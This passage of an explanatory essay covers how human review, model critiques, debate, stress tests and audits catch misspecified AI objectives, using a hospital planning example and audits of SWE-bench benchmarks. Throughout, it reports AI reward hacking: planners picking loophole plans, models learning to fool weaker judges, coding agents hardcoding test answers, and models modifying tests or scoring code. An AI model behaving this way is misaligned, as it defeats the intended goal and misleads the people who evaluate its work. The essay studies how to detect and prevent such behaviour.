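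Reviewers may also be paying less attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracked AI research projects on GitHub. By June 2026, human reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on changes in early 2024. For changes made without AI, the figure was 46%. Better code could explain part of the decline, and according to the study, the trend is only suggestive evidence of reduced attention.

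Even a correct refusal does little to fix the objective if nobody records the reason. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found no visible reason for 33.1% of the rejected pull requests it examined. If the second manager clicks "refuse" without giving a reason, the objective stays the same, and the planner's next plan may exploit the same gap.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) responds differently to the shortage of reviewers' time. It proposes that agents check every change, while people state the requirements precisely and step in when an agent's reasoning is uncertain or the stakes are high. This could work well for errors about T, since an agent can check thousands of changes without getting tired. But the hospital's managers made their mistake when stating the requirements. An agent that has confirmed the queue's 10 points has no uncertainty to report, so a manager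 would see the plan only if someone had already marked it as high-stakes.

### Critiques written by models

A model can help a reviewer by writing a critique, a list of possible faults with reasons the reviewer can check. It can also read material that people tend to skip. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists rated reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. Several were impressed that AI reviewers had examined the authors' code, and one remarked that a human reviewer would not have opened it. These ratings depend on the scientists' judgment, because nobody had a complete list of the papers' faults.

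Other researchers plant errors in papers so that they know which errors there are to find. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71, the worst found 30, and all the systems together found 93. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the coding agent Claude Code, working without a set format, found 28.8% of the errors planted in astrophysics papers and 34.4% of those in machine-learning papers. Two specialised reviewing models found less than 3% in either field.

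The seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were all omissions, information he had deleted from a paper. The fault in the hospital's target is also an omission, because it leaves out the time before handover. Seven cases are too few to show that critics are generally bad at noticing what is missing. Litvak also didn't count false alarms, so the scores don't show how many a reader would have to sort through.

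A critique helps only if the reviewer uses it well. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, measured this with debt cases where the defendant never responded. Attorneys at the Los Angeles court have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements. Of 188 cases the court had decided for the creditor, the researchers found that 4% had defects serious enough that the court should have refused the judgment.

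One assistant for checking legal requirements cites the passages that support each conclusion. In a trial with 66 law students, those who used it were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster on the average requirement. The requirements were fixed and had known answers. If the law had left out a safeguard that debtors need, the assistant would have helped the students approve cases lacking that safeguard more quickly.

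Better presentation can also make reviewers more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. In the last study, a new display listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and they were more confident in the agent's answer when they missed an error.

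Listing assumptions could still help when the objective is wrong. A line reading "waiting starts at handover" would give the hospital manager something specific to object to. In the first of the three studies, people's idea of a correct result sometimes changed as they watched the agent work. A manager likewise might not realise that she cares about time in the ambulance until she sees a plan that ignores it.

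### Debate between models

In debate, a method Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. Each debater gains by exposing the other's mistakes, so the judge has to recognise a good objection but doesn't have to come up with it.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether debate helps judges correct their judgments about little-known scientific and technological developments. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, whereas talking to a single AI adviser that argued for one side left it at about 50%. With two possible answers, 57.6% is only modestly better than guessing, although many of these judges started with a false belief.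 Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

Good rhetoric can undo some of the benefit. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about detective stories with known culprits. The researchers rewrote one side's arguments, for instance to make them longer or use more jargon. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. They kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one AI judge, so a typical style change might have less effect. But training debaters to win would also favour whatever style sways the judge.

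In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker AI model as the judge. In some runs, a critic argued against each solution. Without the critic, the model learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. With the critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed high for much longer. Accuracy reached 77.3% in training with an exact answer checker.

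The researchers had to limit the critic to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. They also cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

Even a simple version of the method can help when the model is wrong, which is when help matters most. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave people answers from a model that was right 75% of the time. Showing them the model's arguments for both possible answers improved their accuracy on the questions the model got wrong, but not overall. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier, more encouraging experiment and found that people had probably done well partly because they knew facts the model didn't. That advantage shrinks as models learn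 more. A manager's advantage in knowing her own aims may last longer, though a model can learn a lot about those too.

These debate experiments all used questions with known answers, and none had people judge a plan that met its stated objective but defeated the purpose. In the hospital, a debate about whether the queue adds 10 points would only confirm that it does. If the question were whether patients would get treated sooner, the debater opposing the plan would have good reason to mention the ambulances, and the manager could see the point even if she hadn't thought of it herself.

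### How much one reviewer can stop

The protection a reviewer gives depends on how often the planner picks a loophole plan in the first place. Let $p$ be the chance that it does and $c$ the share of loophole plans that the reviewer catches. The chance that a loophole plan is both selected and approved is

$$p(1-c)$$

Suppose the reviewer catches 70% of loophole plans. On the earlier list of 101 plans, the planner picked the loophole plan about 2% of the time with one check per plan and 91% of the time with 256. The chance that the planner picks the loophole plan and the reviewer misses it is therefore 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.6% with one check per plan and 0.91 × 0.3 = 27% with 256. To get back to 0.6% with 256 checks per plan, the reviewer would have to catch 99.3% of loophole plans.

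The table also gives the share of approved plans that are loophole plans, assuming that the reviewer approves every sound plan:

| Loophole plans caught | Loophole selected and approved, if picked 2% of the time | Loophole selected and approved, if picked 91% of the time | Share of approved plans that are loopholes, if picked 91% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.2% | 55% | 86% |
| 70% | 0.6% | 27% | 75% |
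| 90% | 0.2% | 9% | 50% |
| 99% | 0.02% | 0.9% | 9% |

The rate in the first row is close to the rate at which people fixed silent defects in the coding study. In the third row, the reviewer stops nine out of ten loophole plans, but half of the plans she approves are still loophole plans because the planner rarely sends her any other kind.

In the original example, a sound plan was worth 1 and the loophole plan −10. Suppose a refused plan is worth 0 because nothing happens. If 91% of the planner's plans use the loophole, the reviewer has to catch slightly more than 99% of those for using the planner to be better than doing nothing. These figures assume that the planner submits one plan and stops if the reviewer refuses it. If it can keep submitting plans, more loophole plans get through.

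The calculation also uses a fixed catch rate, but more checking could raise or lower it. A plan with a thousand consistent simulations behind it looks well supported, and people in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies often justified accepting a wrong answer by saying the agent's process had been reasonable. But thorough checking can also uncover the detail a reviewer needs. The hospital's planner had to read the software's rules to learn that the clock starts at handover, and a manager who sees that line in its report has a better chance of noticing the patients in the ambulances.

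## Tests aimed at the objective instead of the plan's score

The manager who spots the line about handover finds the fault in the target by chance while reviewing one plan. Designers can also look for such faults on purpose by testing the target itself.

### Verification and validation

Software engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a product meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification matches what people need. Barry Boehm summed these up as asking whether engineers are building the product right and whether they are building the right product. Everything the hospital's planner did to confirm the ambulance queue's 10 points was verification. Validation would mean finding out whether a higher recorded share gets patients treated sooner.

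Experience with safety-critical software suggests that the second question deserves much of the effort. Robyn Lutz examined 387 software errors that testers found in the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The safety-related ones came most often from gaps between the written requirements and what the system needed to work, or from misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the spacecraft. Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the 1986 study of separately written programs, has argued that most accidents involving software also come from flawed requirements. In 1996, a software error destroyed the European Space Agency's Ariane 5 rocket and a payload worth $500 million. The requirements had changed since Ariane 4, and the developers had not carried the changes through to every part of the design.

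Faults of this kind are also cheaper to fix early. Boehm found that fixing a requirements error once a system is in use can cost 100 times as much as fixing it while the requirements are being written.

### Varying what should not matter

One way to test an objective is to work out which features earn a plan its points, then change a feature that should make no difference and see whether the score moves. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are two versions of a plan that are equally good by the intended standard, so $V(a) = V(b)$. Then

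$$T(b) - T(a) = \big[T(b) - V(b)\big] - \big[T(a) - V(a)\big]$$

Any difference in their scores on T therefore comes from misspecification. The hospital's managers could simulate the same month twice, with patients waiting in a corridor in one version and in ambulances in the other. Each patient would see a doctor at the same time in both. If the recorded share rises by 10 points although nobody is treated sooner, the managers have found the loophole before any planner proposes using it.

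Designers usually see U and not T, so a change in the score could also come from the estimator. If padding raises an answer's score, as in the rubric experiment, someone has to apply the rubric carefully by hand to find the cause. If the padded answer still earns more points, the fault is in the rubric.

Akter and colleagues developed tests of this kind for AI evaluators in 2026. As Afrin and Shihab describe them, these "evaluator stress tests" use controlled changes to tell whether a score rose because of exploitable features or because of better content. For instance, a designer might reformat an answer without changing what it says and check that its score stays the same.

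The reverse test is to worsen something that ought to matter and check that the score falls. If the managers double the time simulated patients spend in ambulances and the recorded share doesn't drop, the target leaves out something that matters.

*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) applies this idea to user simulators, programs that stand in for users so that developers can test an AI agent without recruiting people. The researchers planted ten distortions, such as feedback biased towards one agent or a change in the simulated user's goal. Three existing sets of evaluation measures each detected only five or six. The researchers' own set detected all ten, but the researchers also chose the distortions, so the result doesn't show how well their measures would detect others.

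Both tests depend on someone knowing what should and shouldn't matter. If the managers never think about where the clock starts, they won't vary it. Some features, such as the length of an answer, are also hard to classify, because a longer answer may be padded, more complete, or both.

### Measuring what the objective leaves out

Designers can also list what else a plan would change, measure those outcomes, and look for cases where the score rises but the outcomes don't improve. The hospital's managers might record how long ambulance crews wait outside, or how many patients die within 30 days.

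In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) automated such comparisons for agents in games and simulated robots. One of their six detectors learns the usual ratio between the training reward and the true objective, then flags attempts where the ratio shifts sharply. Another checks whether the two stop moving together. The other four look for signs such as unusual sequences of actions. On 2,156 attempts labelled by three experts, the system found 81.7% of the reward hacking cases, and 78.4% of the attempts it flagged were real cases. The detectors did not vary any features, so these figures are not evidence about stress tests.

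Much of the work went into defining the true objective. Five specialists each proposed definitions, such as energy efficiency for a robot or purchases instead of clicks for a recommendation system, and then rated them over three rounds until they agreed. Two of the detectors need data on the quantities in these definitions, which the simulations supply but a hospital would have to collect.

Extra measurements don't always help much. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents problems they could cheat on, for example by writing the answers to known test cases directly into the program. Adding tests the agents had not seen improved detection only minimally, but a language model judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases.

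The measurement also has to be one the agent can't alter. NIST, the US standards institute, warns that agents able to write and run code have many more unintended ways to complete a test, and cites METR's observation of models modifying the tests or the scoring code. An ambulance service's log is useful partly because neither the planner nor the emergency department controls it.

Managers can overlook an outcome, and some harms appear only after measurement ends. Managers should also keep some outcomes out of the planner's score and use them as checks.

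### Running a small trial

In a trial, people carry out the plan on a small scale and judge the results by the intended standard. The hospital could run the new rota for two weeks, measure how long patients wait to see a doctor after arriving, and go back to the old rota if the wait doesn't get shorter. The managers should decide in advance what result would make them stop, because an improvement in the recorded share might otherwise tempt them to continue.

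A trial can reveal effects that nobody thought to simulate, such as doctors on the new rota being too tired to work quickly. It also replaces a prediction of T with a measurement, which removes estimator bias for the period and place of the trial. Neither benefit helps if the managers judge the trial by the recorded share.

Small trials often miss rare harms. If a plan seriously harms one patient in a thousand, a trial with 500 patients has a 61% chance of including no such case. A plan may also work in one hospital but fail when every hospital in the region adopts it. After a trial, the managers can withdraw a rota, but they can't undo the harm to a patient whose condition worsened in an ambulance, so they should use the existing ambulance log before they consider trying the queue.

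Simulated people make a trial safer, but its result may then depend on how they behave. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) proposes a check for this. Keep the system, the scenario and the measures fixed, and change only the program that plays one human role. Let $\Delta m_P$ be the system's advantage over a baseline on measure $m$ when version $P$ plays the role. The researchers must report the dependence whenever

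$$\operatorname{sign}(\Delta m_{P_1}) \neq \operatorname{sign}(\Delta m_{P_2})$$

Suppose the rota beats the old schedule when simulated doctors accept every late shift, but does worse when some of them call in sick. The managers then know the result depends on how they assume doctors will behave. If the rota does better in both simulations, they still don't know whether either one is realistic. The proposal therefore suggests adding records of real behaviour, or a smaller trial with real people, where feasible.

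### Auditing accepted answers

In an audit, an auditor samples the answers or plans that an evaluator accepted and determines whether they are good by the intended standard. This provides information that a verifier's own record can't.

If a fraction $f$ of accepted answers are wrong, the chance that $n$ random audits find at least one wrong answer is

$$1 - (1-f)^n$$

If 1% of answers are wrong, 100 random audits have a 63% chance of finding at least one wrong answer, and 300 have a 95% chance. But a planner doesn't choose its plans at random. In the earlier list of 100 sound plans and one loophole plan, auditing 20 plans at random would miss the loophole plan 80% of the time. Auditing the plan the planner selects would catch the loophole plan whenever the planner chose it. Designers need both kinds of audit, because a random sample shows how common errors are.

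A single early audit can also be misleading. Moya and colleagues trained simple simulated models with a faulty verifier and varied how many of the accepted answers were wrong at the start. Accuracy rose during training when 10% were wrong and fell throughout when half were wrong. When 30% were wrong, accuracy rose at first and then fell, so an auditor who stopped checking after the rise would have missed the decline.

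### Using audits to correct training

Moya and colleagues also use audits to change what a model learns. Training adjusts the model's parameters in small steps, each in the direction that raises the verifier's acceptance rate fastest. Accepted answers are either right or wrong, so the acceptance rate is

$$p = p_G + p_H$$

where $p_G$ is the chance that the model writes a right answer and $p_H$ is the chance that it writes a wrong one that the verifier accepts. (This assumes that the verifier never rejects a right answer.)

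The audits identify some of the accepted wrong answers. From these, the method estimates $h$, the direction in parameter space that raises $p_H$ fastest, and pushes the other way. The difficulty is that right and wrong answers depend on the same parameters, so moving straight against $h$ can make right answers rarer too. The method avoids this by first removing the part of $h$ that lies along $g$, the direction that raises the acceptance rate:

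$$u = -\lambda\left(h - \frac{g \cdot h}{\lVert g \rVert^2}\,g\right)$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. Because $u$ is perpendicular to $g$, a very small step along $u$ leaves the acceptance rate unchanged, so any probability it takes from wrong accepted answers must go to correct accepted ones. Moya and colleagues call this a projected audit correction.

An invented model with two parameters shows the effect. Say that raising the first parameter slightly changes $p_G$ at a rate of 4 and $p_H$ at a rate of 1, and that raising the second changes them at rates of −1 and 1. Then $g$ is (5, 0) and $h$ is (1, 1), and removing the part of $h$ along $g$ leaves (0, 1). With a correction strength of 6, the rates of change are:

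| Training step | Right answers | Accepted wrong answers | All accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier's reward alone | +20 | +5 | +25 |
| With a correction straight against $h$ | +2 | −7 | −5 |
| With the projected correction | +26 | −1 | +25 |

Moving straight against $h$ removes more wrong answers than the projected correction does, but gives up nearly all the progress on right ones. The projected correction keeps that progress and adds to it, but at a strength below 5 it would only slow the rise in accepted wrong answers.

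Moya and colleagues tested the method on the digit-replacement task, where ordinary training had left only 2.2% of answers right. With the correction, 97.2% were right when they audited every accepted answer, and 95.2% when they audited a random quarter. When they audited only a quarter, each wrong answer they found counted four times, to stand in for those nobody audited. This weighting keeps the estimate right on average, but the estimate gets noisier as audits become rarer.

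The task favoured the method. Every answer had a known correct version, so the audits never made mistakes. Before this training, the model had also learned from examples of which 30% were right, so it already produced right answers that the correction could strengthen. The method's guarantee assumes exact gradients and audits that cover every kind of error the model makes and the verifier accepts. Partial coverage can still work if the audited errors point the correction in roughly the right direction. The correction does nothing about wrong answers that both the auditor and the verifier accept.

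To do an audit, the hospital would follow up patients from plans that raised the recorded share. That takes weeks, while checking a digit takes a fraction of a second, which limits how many audits the managers could do.

### Two coding benchmarks that failed their own audits

Benchmarks for AI coding show how long a faulty objective can remain in place despite repeated use. SWE-bench Verified, the source of the changes that METR's maintainers reviewed, contains 500 software problems. A model receives a problem description and the existing code, and it passes if its change satisfies tests that it never sees. The intended value is a fix for the problem as described, while the stated objective is to pass the tests.

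The benchmark had already been through a round of validation. Three engineers had independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, and OpenAI, the developer of the GPT models, had kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit. It covered the 138 problems that an OpenAI model called o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

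- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests demanded details that a correct solution didn't need. In one, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name would fail.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for work that the description left out. One problem came from a change that fixed three faults, but the description covered only one.
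- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous flaws.

More runs would not have repaired these tests. A correct fix without a function called `get_annotation` fails on the sixty-fourth run just as it does on the first. The repeated failures helped OpenAI decide where to look, but OpenAI couldn't tell from them whether a problem was hard or its tests were faulty. The engineers determined which was true by comparing the tests with the description.

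The 59.4% figure is a share of only the problems that o3 struggled with. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark, and the real share could be higher because the audit left out 362 problems. Auditing problems that a model fails is less likely to reveal tests that accept bad work than tests that reject correct work, because a model passes the tests that accept bad work. METR's maintainers turned down many changes that had passed, so the benchmark had both kinds of faulty test.

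GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, but the model's reasoning showed that it knew about the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI then found that models from three companies could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions from memory. It concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training.

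OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where the same search had found fewer and milder signs of memorised answers. Scores on its 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported an audit of those problems. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 problems for review. After AI agents investigated each one, a researcher judged 200 to be broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged problem, and 249 were classed as broken, or 34.1%. Neither group reviewed the 445 problems the filter had passed, so neither count includes any broken problems it missed.

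The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little, which let incomplete fixes pass and are the most likely to reward a loophole. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's problems, compared with 4.1% for the agents in the AI-assisted review. The agents still found many real faults by running the tests and reading the surrounding code, so more computing power can help designers find a bad objective if they use it to examine the objective.

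OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, OpenAI named no replacement, and the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its coding index in mid-June.

### Which checks reach which errors

The table compares these tests with the other checks a designer might use. The last column shows whether each check can reveal a misspecification, but someone still has to reject the plan or rewrite the objective. The entries for other evaluators and for people depend on how much their errors differ from the planner's and on how many faults reviewers catch in practice.

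| Check | Random error | Estimator bias | Misspecification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the same check | Shrinks | Stays | Stays hidden |
| A better estimator of T | May shrink | Shrinks | Stays hidden |
| Another model with the same criteria | Shrinks if the models' random errors differ | May shrink if the models' biases differ | Stays hidden |
| An evaluator with a different question | The new evaluator adds its own | Can reveal it if the two answers conflict | Can reveal it if the new question is closer to V |
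| Human review | Varies between reviewers | Can reveal it if the reviewer checks the estimate against other evidence | Can reveal it if the reviewer understands the plan and judges it by V |
| An outcome trial judged by V | Shrinks as the trial grows | Can reveal it by comparing predicted with measured T | Can reveal it in the outcomes that people measure while the trial lasts |
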